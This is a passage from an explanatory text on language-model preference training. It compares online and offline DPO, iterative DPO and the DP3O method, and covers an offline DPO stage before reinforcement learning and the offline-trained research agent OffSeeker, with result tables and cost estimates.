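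Fresh samples do not protect abilities that the judge does not score. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When Lanchantin and colleagues combined maths and chat prompts in one run, the model scored 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the conflict between chat and maths came from leaving maths out of training.

### Why fresh samples help

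*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines why online training does better than offline training. Both used the IPO loss, so they differed mainly in the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled four public datasets, and the team treated its judgements as the ground truth. The 770-million-parameter offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, the team first trained a preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge fresh responses.

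At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The team had tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so insufficient offline tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They tested five other explanations.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement on three of the four datasets |
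| Offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little relationship |
| The loss contrasts two responses | Use a loss without a contrast | The gap remained |
| The policies are too small | Train larger policies | The gap remained |

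Training on the shuffled data is the most informative test. In their original order, the saved pairs would reproduce the online run, because every update would be the same. After shuffling, the policy learns from the same responses but often at the wrong time. Early in training it may receive comparisons between responses it cannot yet write, and later between responses it no longer writes. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the data can lag somewhat behind the policy.

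This result also limits what Song and colleagues' theorem can explain, because a dataset may contain the right responses and still train the policy less effectively than new responses from the current policy. In a single round of offline training, Tang and colleagues got better results when the responses resembled those of the starting model. This supports using the SFT model to generate the pairs when it already produces useful answers.

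The online policies over-optimised too. As they moved away from the original data, the preference model became less accurate on their responses. Training on fresh responses therefore requires a reliable way to evaluate them, and a team running many rounds may have to collect new human labels for its preference model.

### How much comes from the preference model

Iterative DPO adds fresh samples and a separate preference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the preference model accounts for much of the gain. They trained preference models and DPO policies from the same checkpoints on the same data, then tested how well each identified the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses. The preference models were more accurate and better at estimating how often one response would beat another.

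Besides the simpler target described earlier, a possible reason is that a preference model has less freedom to fit noise in the data. When the team flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise the flipped labels but the preference model could not.

Their offline method, DP3O, uses the preference model to replace each yes-or-no label with a probability. Let p = σ(β × margin) be the policy's predicted probability that the chosen response wins, and q the preference model's. The loss is

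−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), with t = α + (1 − α)q.

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. In the worked pair from the section on DPO, p was 0.73 after training. If q is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the target t is 0.8. The pair's weight in the gradient, before multiplying by β, is 0.8 − 0.73 = 0.07, compared with 0.27 under DPO. The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, so training no longer pushes the two responses apart without limit.

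The team compared the methods on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a larger reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. The table gives the average win rate against the starting model and the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
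| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. The paper describes the two methods' performance as comparable, but with clean labels DP3O closed only half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The results were closer on Mistral 7B, where DP3O took about half as long as iterative DPO.

A better preference model cannot explain the whole online advantage. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiment, a program labelled the answers in every run, and refreshing those answers still added about five points. Most likely, better labels and current responses both help, in proportions that depend on the task.

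Iterative DPO trains on the preference model's choices in every round, so a bad preference model can keep pushing the policy in the wrong direction. With 45% of labels flipped, the second and third rounds made the policy worse. DP3O limits the damage by using the preference model's uncertainty and staying with the original responses.

### An offline stage before reinforcement learning

Offline and online training can also follow one another. The Olmo team trained Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct with DPO on their mix of delta-learning and judged pairs, then with reinforcement learning.

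| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO accounts for 15 of the 50 points gained on AIME and for all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, though reinforcement learning then lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by about ten points. Safety fell by three points during DPO and barely recovered afterwards. A team that cares most about conversation might prefer the DPO checkpoint to the final model.

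Training on fixed pairs first may also make the later reinforcement learning more efficient, because GRPO learns from a problem only when some of its sampled answers are right and others are wrong. If every problem were equally hard and the software sampled eight answers to each, about 50% of problems would produce this mix at a success rate of 8.2%, and about 88% would at 23.3%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the improvement would be smaller. The stage scores alone cannot establish that DPO has this effect, because they include no run that skipped it.

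### Agents with expensive samples

Fresh samples take much more time and money to collect when the model has to act. A research agent, for example, may search the web and read pages many times before it answers. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. Fifty updates required about $350 of web searches, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

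They then trained OffSeeker entirely offline, starting from Qwen 3 8B. SFT used 33,000 successful research sessions. For DPO, the SFT model attempted each task several times and a judge model scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer 8B, trained online |
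|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three benchmarks and lost on three, and their averages are almost equal. This shows that an agent trained offline can compete with one of the same size trained online, but it is not a direct test of the two methods because the systems used different training data. Some larger agents trained online remain far ahead, such as Tongyi DeepResearch, which scored 46.7 on BrowseComp-zh.

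Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's search cost during training as zero, which leaves out the cost of collecting the data. Their tasks took an average of 11.2 tool calls, so at their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 sessions would cost up to about $370, not counting failed sessions and the attempts for DPO. Reusing the data saves money because a team can test nine settings on the same sessions without another search, while nine GRPO runs of 50 updates would cost over $3,000.

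### Choosing between them

Fresh samples can only improve behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, leaving no good answer to prefer. Zhao and colleagues point out that outside data can introduce behaviour that a model would not reliably produce, while the model's own responses are better for correcting its existing behaviour.

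Before collecting another round of preference pairs, a team can sample answers to a few hundred prompts from the offline model and read those that lose to the SFT model's answers. If these contain faults that are missing from the rejected responses in the existing data, fresh pairs are likely to help. If the faults are already common there, the team should first check the labels and the strength of training.

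| Situation | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| People must judge the responses, or each attempt is expensive | Fixed pairs, written by the starting model if it is good enough |
| The model rarely produces the desired behaviour | SFT and fixed pairs from a stronger source |
| Labels are noisy and there is little compute for new responses | Fixed pairs with probabilities from a preference model |
| An automatic judge is reliable and offline gains have levelled off | Iterative DPO, or new responses every 10 to 100 updates |
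| A program can check answers and the model sometimes succeeds | An offline stage, then online reinforcement learning |
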